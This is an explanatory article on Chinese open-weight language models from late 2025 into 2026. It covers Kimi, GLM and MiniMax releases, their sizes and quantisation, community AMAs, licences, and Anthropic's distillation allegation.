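Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists it as the same size as the July model, with the same kind of modified MIT licence, which requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggested that the clause might reflect a worry about American companies building on cheap Chinese models without saying so.

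*Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* reported that K2 Thinking reasoned at length before answering and could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, thinking between calls. Moonshot published scores of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 60.2% on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. AI News' *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) called it the first open model to claim to beat the best closed ones, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on major benchmarks. It scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 65.8% for K2 in July. K2 Thinking also came first in Artificial Analysis's own test of tool use in telephone-company customer service.

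For people who wanted to run the model, the main novelty was its precision. Hobbyists normally quantise a model after training. Moonshot instead used quantisation-aware training, which simulates the loss of precision during training so that the model can adjust to it. It published the expert weights at 4 bits each (INT4) and left the attention layers at 16 bits. Compared with 8-bit versions, this halved the memory needed and roughly doubled the speed. Moonshot had also run all its published benchmarks at 4 bits, so members were downloading the same version that Moonshot had tested.

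The r/LocalLLaMA release thread for Kimi K2 Thinking had an activity figure of 778 when AI News recorded it, and a second thread linking to the files had 250. AI News' machine summaries describe commenters as impressed by the benchmark scores but unhappy about the hardware the model needed. The download was about 600 GB, down from 959 GB for the July version. Commenters said running it required more than 512 GB of RAM and a graphics card with at least 32 GB of memory.

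The 4-bit file on a volunteer's Hugging Face page, *Kimi K2 Thinking GGUF*, takes 543.6 binary gigabytes (GiB). A machine with 512 GiB of ordinary memory and 32 GiB on the graphics card has 544 GiB in total, which leaves almost nothing for the conversation or the operating system.

The volunteer had to change one line of llama.cpp's conversion code to make this file. Four bits can represent 16 values, but Moonshot seemed to have used only 15, so the program's standard 4-bit format did not quite match the original. With the change, the file predicted a sample of text as well as an 8-bit version of about a terabyte. The volunteer thanked r/LocalLLaMA members for tips on running and testing models, and asked Moonshot about the missing value on Hugging Face.

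One forum member, Charuru, thought that even eight professional graphics cards with 96 GB each were inadequate because they lack NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between cards. Their combined 768 GB is enough for the weights. The effect of a slower link depends on how the software divides the work. A slow link is adequate if each card handles its own group of layers, because the card passes on only a small amount of data when it finishes. If all the cards share every layer, they must wait for one another at each layer, and the delays add up.

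In an example of the first case, another member networked several AMD computers and found that raising the connection from 10 to about 50 gigabits a second barely changed the speed of llama.cpp, according to AI News' *a quiet day* (2025). Commenters objected that llama.cpp works through the layers in sequence, so the test could not show what happens when machines share the work of each layer. One gave the example of gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers. An ordinary network might add 250 microseconds at each layer, or 9 milliseconds per token, which alone would cap the speed at 111 tokens a second. Eight cards without NVLink could therefore run K2 Thinking, but probably well below the speed they are capable of.

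Apple machines could already run it at a usable pace. An MLX developer generated about 3,500 tokens in just under four minutes on two Mac Studios, at roughly 15 tokens a second. A desktop limited to 5 tokens a second would need almost 12 minutes. Long reasoning makes slow hardware more frustrating because the user has to wait for it to finish before the answer begins.

K2 Thinking strengthened the case that Chinese labs led in open weights. On the day of the release, Willison (2025) quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi were becoming household names and that Z.ai might join them in 2026. LMArena voters ranked K2 Thinking second among open models and tied for seventh overall, slightly lower than one would expect from its benchmark scores.

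By late November, Google and Anthropic had released stronger closed models. The Cognitive Revolution then placed GLM-4.6 19th, next to K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, and called these four Chinese models the best open ones. It was introducing an interview in which Li had pointed out that Qwen3-Max was closed, but the other three still support the claim. GLM-4.6 was about 65 rating points behind the leaders, so voters would prefer its answer to a leader's about 40% of the time.

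### Moonshot's AMA

On 10 November Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and two colleagues answered questions on r/LocalLLaMA. The Kimi developer site later republished six exchanges that the company chose as highlights. AI News collected further answers from posts on X about the session.

A member asked about K2 Thinking's speed, which nobody seemed to be discussing even though the model looked well suited to complex agents. Moonshot acknowledged training it to use relatively many thinking tokens because this gave the best results. The team recommended its faster paid service and said that the 4-bit weights also helped. AI News' sources added that Moonshot had chosen 4-bit integers partly to make the model cheaper to run on graphics cards older than Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has hardware support for another 4-bit format. Home users with older cards also benefited from this choice.

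The team answered that the hardest part of the work was interleaved thinking and tool use, a relatively new behaviour for language models that took a lot of work to get right. MiniMax's warning about passing back earlier reasoning shows one way this behaviour can fail after training. Users reported another, in which long runs through the marketplace OpenRouter sometimes broke down, and they advised going to Moonshot directly.

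Someone also asked whether K2's distinctive creative writing was intentional or accidental. The team replied that it enjoyed the style too, and that style was an important part of its later training data and its evaluations. The qualities that K2's admirers had praised in July were therefore at least partly deliberate. The answer did not cover the complaints about invented facts and overloaded metaphors.

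The team also said that a widely repeated figure for the cost of training K2 Thinking, about $4.6 million, was not an official number. CNBC had reported it, citing one unnamed source. Moonshot said it had trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under earlier American export rules. On another, less technical Reddit forum, a thread stating the figure as fact reached an activity of 1,196, more than either r/LocalLLaMA thread about the release. One commenter there doubted it and recalled similar claims about DeepSeek that had proved misleading. The figure is weak evidence about how cheaply Chinese labs can train a model, because there is no official number and no account of what the $4.6 million covered.

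### Longer conversations and the plans for K3

One member wanted a context window of a million tokens, four times K2 Thinking's, for uses such as legal work. The team had built one before but found it too expensive to serve, and said it would return to longer windows.

Long conversations take a lot of memory, largely because ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the stored record of the conversation keeps growing. At Yi-34B's rate, a million tokens would take 240 GB for a single user, though K2 stores its record more compactly.

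Moonshot developed Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) to reduce this overhead. A KDA layer keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. A summary can lose details, so Moonshot combined KDA layers with full-attention layers. If three in four layers used KDA, for example, the growing part of the record would shrink by three quarters. AI News reported that Moonshot had released Kimi Linear, a much smaller research model built this way, at the end of October.

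A member asked whether the next flagship would use KDA. The team answered that the KDA hybrid had scored higher than full attention in like-for-like comparisons and was faster and cheaper to train and run. The team thought related ideas would probably appear in K3. When asked when K3 would arrive, they joked that it would come before Sam Altman's trillion-dollar data centre.

MiniMax had just reached the opposite conclusion. One of its engineers said that while training M2, the team had tried linear attention (the family KDA belongs to) and attention limited to recent text. The team dropped both because the model became worse at reasoning that links several facts, and M2 uses full attention throughout. The companies tested different designs on different models, so both results may be right.

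In the ChinaTalk interview, Li gave another reason for caution about long context windows, saying that models advertised with a million tokens often work well only within the first 60,000 to 100,000. Z.ai wanted to extend the range in which its models worked well, and in the meantime it could compress long conversations to fit. Yi's users had found a similar gap between advertised and useful length two years earlier.

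### Requests for smaller models

Moonshot's answers gave members several things to look forward to, including image input for K2, which the team said it was working on. But none of the six exchanges that the company republished offered a smaller K2. Commenters on the release thread had made a modest request for one with 960 billion total parameters and 24 billion active. At 4 bits, this model would take 480 GB and fit in 512 GB of ordinary memory, while its active parameters would take 12 GB and fit on a 16 GB graphics card. It would still have needed far more memory than an ordinary gaming computer has.

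Z.ai planned models closer to what home users could run. At the end of October, Li said the company would release GLM-4.6-Air and a 30-billion-parameter model within a couple of weeks, along with a new model for images. The 30-billion-parameter model would need 15 GB at 4 bits, so it would fit on a 24 GB card, the same advantage that had made Yi-34B attractive.

Z.ai already trained models of 9 and 30 billion parameters to test ideas before risking them on a 355-billion-parameter run, and Li said that nine in ten of those experiments failed. An experimental model still needs a lot of work before it is worth releasing. Li expected both smaller models to be out by the time the interview appeared. When The Cognitive Revolution republished the interview about a month after the recording, the introduction still named GLM-4.6 as Z.ai's latest model and didn't mention either smaller model.

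## 2026: larger models and requests for smaller ones

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and within two days three of its staff were answering questions on r/LocalLLaMA. The model added image and video input, which the team had said in November it was working on. Like the other K2 models, it had about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The download was 595 GB.

### The Kimi K2.5 AMA

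The session lasted three hours and drew about 187 comments, according to Nuñez's VentureBeat report *Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026). AI-RADAR reported that the team kept replying over the next 24 hours.

Many of the early questions were about size. One member asked why Moonshot didn't make smaller models alongside its flagship, and suggested 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. Another found it hard to celebrate huge models that so many developers couldn't run. Latent Space's *SpaceXai Grok Imagine API* (2026), one of the AI News recaps, recorded interest in a mixture of experts with about 100 billion total parameters and 3 billion active. At 4 bits per parameter, this model would take about 50 GB. A desktop with a memory bandwidth of 80 GB a second would read 1.5 GB per token, so it could generate up to 53 tokens a second.

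One of the Moonshot team replied, "Requests well received!" Another said that Moonshot already had some smaller mixtures of experts on Hugging Face, but that small and large models often need different engineering work. When a user proposed about 100 billion parameters for local use, the team suggested 200 or 300 billion instead, which it thought would keep the model above a "usability threshold" on many tasks. A model that size would take 100 to 150 GB at 4 bits. This was a real concession from a company whose flagship took 595 GB, but the model would still be far too large for the single graphics card that many of the users wanted to run it on.

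Members also complained that K2.5 wrote like a standard helpful assistant. One who had loved K2's personality asked what had happened to it. The team answered that personality changes somewhat with every release and is subjective and hard to measure, and that it hoped to let users adjust it. In November the team had described K2's style as an intentional part of training. It now said the style was hard to keep because Moonshot kept changing its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training, which also changed the kind of writing that scored well. People who preferred the old style could still use K2, because Moonshot couldn't withdraw weights they had already downloaded.

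When asked whether scaling had reached its limit, the team said that good data was growing more slowly than computing power, so ordinary training on internet text would bring smaller gains. It had more hope for Agent Swarm, which lets K2.5 split a task among up to 100 copies of itself. Each copy keeps its own working memory and returns only its result, so the coordinating copy's context doesn't fill up. Moonshot claimed this could make work up to 4.5 times faster, but agreed with sceptics that the gain depends on how easily a task divides. According to Latent Space's *Moonshot Kimi K2.5* (2026), only paying users of the Kimi app had Agent Swarm at launch. The team hoped to release the software that coordinates the copies once it was more stable.

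### Whether running it at home was worthwhile

Willison expected K2.5 to run on two $10,000 Mac Studios, and a developer soon reported about 22 tokens a second on such a pair. Unsloth's smallest version took 240 GB, or under 2 bits per parameter. One member who tried a heavily compressed version found it coherent and good at following instructions. The same member thought its creative writing was logical but badly executed.

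Another member planned to buy a computer with two RTX 4090 cards and 256 GB of ordinary memory to run K2.5, and asked the forum whether the plan made sense. Commenters called the machine inadequate, saying that even a heavily compressed K2.5 needs more than 200 GB of graphics memory. But llama.cpp can split a model between the cards and ordinary memory, so the 240 GB version would fit in this machine's combined 304 GB. Running from ordinary memory alone would limit it to roughly 11 tokens a second. The commenters' advice to consider a paid API was still sensible for anyone who mainly wanted K2.5's answers.

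Moonshot charged $2.50 per million output tokens for K2.5, a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One commenter in a thread recorded by AI News objected that K2.5 used three times as many tokens for the same tasks, so it was really about three times cheaper, not ten. A member asked what reason remained to run models locally, apart from privacy, when API prices were falling so fast. The thread's activity figure had reached 1,053 by 29 January, compared with 686 for the AMA. Commenters mentioned working offline while travelling and relying on a model that no vendor could change. One thought investors were subsidising the low prices, which would rise once a company had a monopoly. Competition between companies hosting the same open weights offers some protection against this.

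### Why the model called itself Claude

In the AMA, a member brought up that K2.5 sometimes identified itself as Claude. The question reflected a suspicion of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Moonshot agreed that K2.5 sometimes gave the wrong name, but said it would usually identify itself as Kimi with a suitable system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). With an empty system prompt, its answer reflected patterns in its training text. Moonshot had increased the share of recent coding material from the internet, and said the name "Claude" seemed especially common in that material.

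This explanation is plausible, because programmers write a great deal about Claude and post its output online. The name alone is therefore poor evidence of deliberate copying. The team also argued that K2.5 beat Claude on several benchmarks, but that doesn't rule out distillation. A company can train a model partly on a rival's answers and then improve it by other means until it scores higher on some tests.

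On 23 February Anthropic made a much more specific accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and said both had concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had got access through resellers.

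Anthropic linked the Moonshot accounts to the company through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It said it had caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The claims are detailed, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders couldn't check them. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the case to argue for American export controls on chips. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the next day, carried no reply from the companies. Moonshot's answer in the AMA came almost four weeks before Anthropic made its claims about fraudulent accounts.

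Even if the accusation is true, it is hard to tell how much Claude's outputs improved the models. If each Moonshot exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, or about 0.05% of the 15 trillion tokens Moonshot used to train K2.5 from K2. However, companies teach skills such as tool use late in training, with much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and a few billion tokens could matter a lot at that stage.

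The accusation drew far more attention on r/LocalLLaMA than the models had. AI News recorded an activity figure of 4,207 for the main thread, compared with 643 for the release of K2.5. Most of the comments it summarised called Anthropic hypocritical, saying it had trained its own models on other people's work without asking. A meme titled "Distillation when you do it. Training when we do it." had an activity figure of 1,098. The charge of hypocrisy had some substance, as Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. But the charge concerns Anthropic's right to object and doesn't settle whether Moonshot and MiniMax did what it alleged.

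One member argued that cheap models owed their abilities to expensive ones, and doubted that companies could protect their investment in the most advanced models. Another was surprised that Anthropic hadn't named Z.ai, and a third said that GLM would also claim to be Claude when prompted. In July 2025, a member had already suspected that GLM-4.5 had learned from Claude.

Anthropic's defenders were mainly people on X. They argued that systematic copying differs from collecting web pages because it can reproduce a model's skill with tools and may leave out its safety controls. Anthropic itself called distillation generally legitimate but objected to the use of false accounts and the breach of its terms. Its warning that copied models would lose their safeguards was unlikely to persuade r/LocalLLaMA, where many members regarded safety filters as paternalistic.

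### MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5

MiniMax and Z.ai had both released new models earlier in February. Z.ai's GLM-5 had 744 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GLM-4.5, while MiniMax kept M2.5 at 229 billion, with 10 billion active. MiniMax said on X that the small active count was intentional.

In forum threads summarised by AI News, one commenter had expected MiniMax's M2.5 to grow to 800 billion parameters to compete with GLM-5, and was impressed that it hadn't. Another pointed out that GLM had doubled in size and Kimi had reached a trillion parameters, while MiniMax had stayed the same size. M2.5 was already within the size range Moonshot had offered as a compromise in its AMA.

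MiniMax held its own AMA on the forum around this time. According to AI-RADAR, its founder and chief executive took part, along with a researcher and the heads of engineering and language-model research.

At 4 bits, M2.5 was slightly too large for a popular kind of computer, one with 128 GB of memory. The weights should take 115 GB, but quantised files usually keep some parts at higher precision, and the file one commenter mentioned was about 130 GB. Unsloth's 3-bit version took 101 GB. In a later thread recorded by AI News, a member with a 128 GB computer using AMD's Strix Halo chip reported that MiniMax models ran well at about 3 bits, while others joked about what such hardware costs. Some hoped that volunteers would remove or merge experts to make a version with about 160 billion parameters, which would take 80 GB at 4 bits and leave room for long conversations.

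GLM-5 needed much more compression to fit on one computer. Unsloth reduced it from 1.65 TB to 241 GB, small enough for a Mac with 256 GB of memory. One commenter doubted that 1-bit or 2-bit versions were useful and thought 3 bits might be a reasonable compromise, but the 3-bit weights take about 280 GB, too much for that Mac. Z.ai was also short of computing power, and according to Latent Space, much of the Reddit discussion of GLM-5 was about the resulting limits on its paid service.

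Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) scored the larger models higher on its index, with GLM-5 at 50, Kimi K2.5 at 47 and M2.5 at 42. It also found that M2.5 made things up more often than its predecessor. MiniMax reported 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of K2.5's 76.8%, but later that month OpenAI advised people to stop using this test because some of its questions had leaked into training data and some of its checks rejected correct solutions. The best argument for M2.5 was that it came fairly close to the leaders while running on a machine that an enthusiast might own.

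### MiniMax changes its licence

MiniMax had released M2 under the MIT licence. M2.7 was the same size, and SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* dates it to 18 March. Its licence allowed commercial use only with MiniMax's written permission. In a Hugging Face discussion called *license*, a user asked whether this restriction applied to someone who downloaded the model and used it to write a commercial application.

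Read literally, MiniMax's licence treated any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation" as commercial, according to the definition BestHub quotes. After complaints, Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said that coding with a copy on one's own hardware was "absolutely allowed and free", and the company revised the licence.

It loosened the terms further for its next model, M3. Lee presented them as a response to feedback that requiring approval for all commercial use was too much, according to PulseAugur's *MiniMax AI releases open-weight multimodal M3 model*. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* sets out the new rules:

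- Non-commercial use is free.
- Any commercial user must display "Built with MiniMax M3".
- A business with annual revenue below $20 million must also notify MiniMax once.
- A business above that level needs written permission.

This was still much stricter than the licence for K2.5, which, like K2's, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Yi's first licence also made businesses apply, but 01.AI later dropped the requirement. MiniMax, which had no such requirement at first, later added one.

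### How the later releases compared with the requests

MiniMax also stopped limiting the size of its models with M3, which it lists at about 428 billion total parameters and 23 billion active. Z.ai kept the main GLM-5 models, up to GLM-5.3, at about 750 billion parameters and added GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion total and 18 billion active. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters and came with a new licence. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November.

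The table compares these models with what members asked for in January. Its sizes assume 4 bits per parameter, except for the two Kimi models, where it gives the size of the published files.

| Model | Total parameters | Weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested: 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | One 24 GB graphics card |
| Requested: 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | Two 24 GB cards |
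| Requested: 100B mixture | 100 billion | 50 GB | A desktop with 64 GB of memory |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 229 billion | 115 GB | A 128 GB computer, barely |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | A 192 GB computer |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 214 GB | A 256 GB computer |
| GLM-5.3 | 750 billion | 375 GB | A 512 GB computer |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 595 GB | Two 512 GB computers |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Four 512 GB computers |

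K3's files average about 4.5 bits per parameter, so home users couldn't shrink them much without going below 4 bits. Compressed as much as Unsloth's smallest K2.5 file, K3 would still take about 650 GB, more than the full K2.5 download. Moonshot nearly tripled the size of its flagship after telling members in January that ordinary scaling would bring smaller gains.

M2.7 was within the range of 200 to 300 billion parameters that Moonshot had suggested, and GLM-5.3-Flash was slightly above it. On a desktop with 80 GB a second of bandwidth, GLM-5.3-Flash could generate about 9 tokens a second, compared with 16 for M2.7. Neither model fits on the computers that most of the January requests were about. Z.ai had a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and in January the creator of llama.cpp suggested settings for using it as a coding agent. But these companies established their reputations in 2026 with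 their large models.

### How far Chinese labs led

Artificial Analysis' February ranking supports the view that had spread on the forum in July 2025. The top five open-weight models were all Chinese, with GLM-5 and K2.5 in the top two places and M2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the next three. In late April, GLM-5.1 scored 1,534 and Kimi K2.6 scored 1,529 on LMArena's web development ranking. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, was slightly ahead at 1,565. Its 36-point lead over Kimi means that voters would prefer Kimi's result about 45% of the time.

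A Mozilla report estimated the lag behind American frontier models at four months. An estimate like this depends on the best model available at the time, which may be a Kimi one month and a DeepSeek the next, so it can't show how far behind each company is. It is also a poor guide to the 2-bit copies that some forum members run, because compression can remove some of the ability that a benchmark measured in the original.

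Usage figures show a wide Chinese lead but give even less information about the individual companies. Hugging Face put the Chinese share of downloads at 41%. Small models tend to dominate such counts because more people can run them and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. A hosting company might serve Kimi to thousands of customers after downloading it once, and all their use would count as one download.

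An August 2026 study looked at which open-weight models researchers used in their papers. Among papers that used only one family of models, Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of the use, and Alibaba's Qwen alone for 49.9%. That leaves 10.6% for all other Chinese families combined, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax. Qwen comes in many sizes, including ones that a university lab can run and retrain on a single graphics card. Its popularity with researchers is some evidence that demand was wide for small models like those r/LocalLLaMA members had requested from Moonshot, and that Alibaba was meeting much of it.
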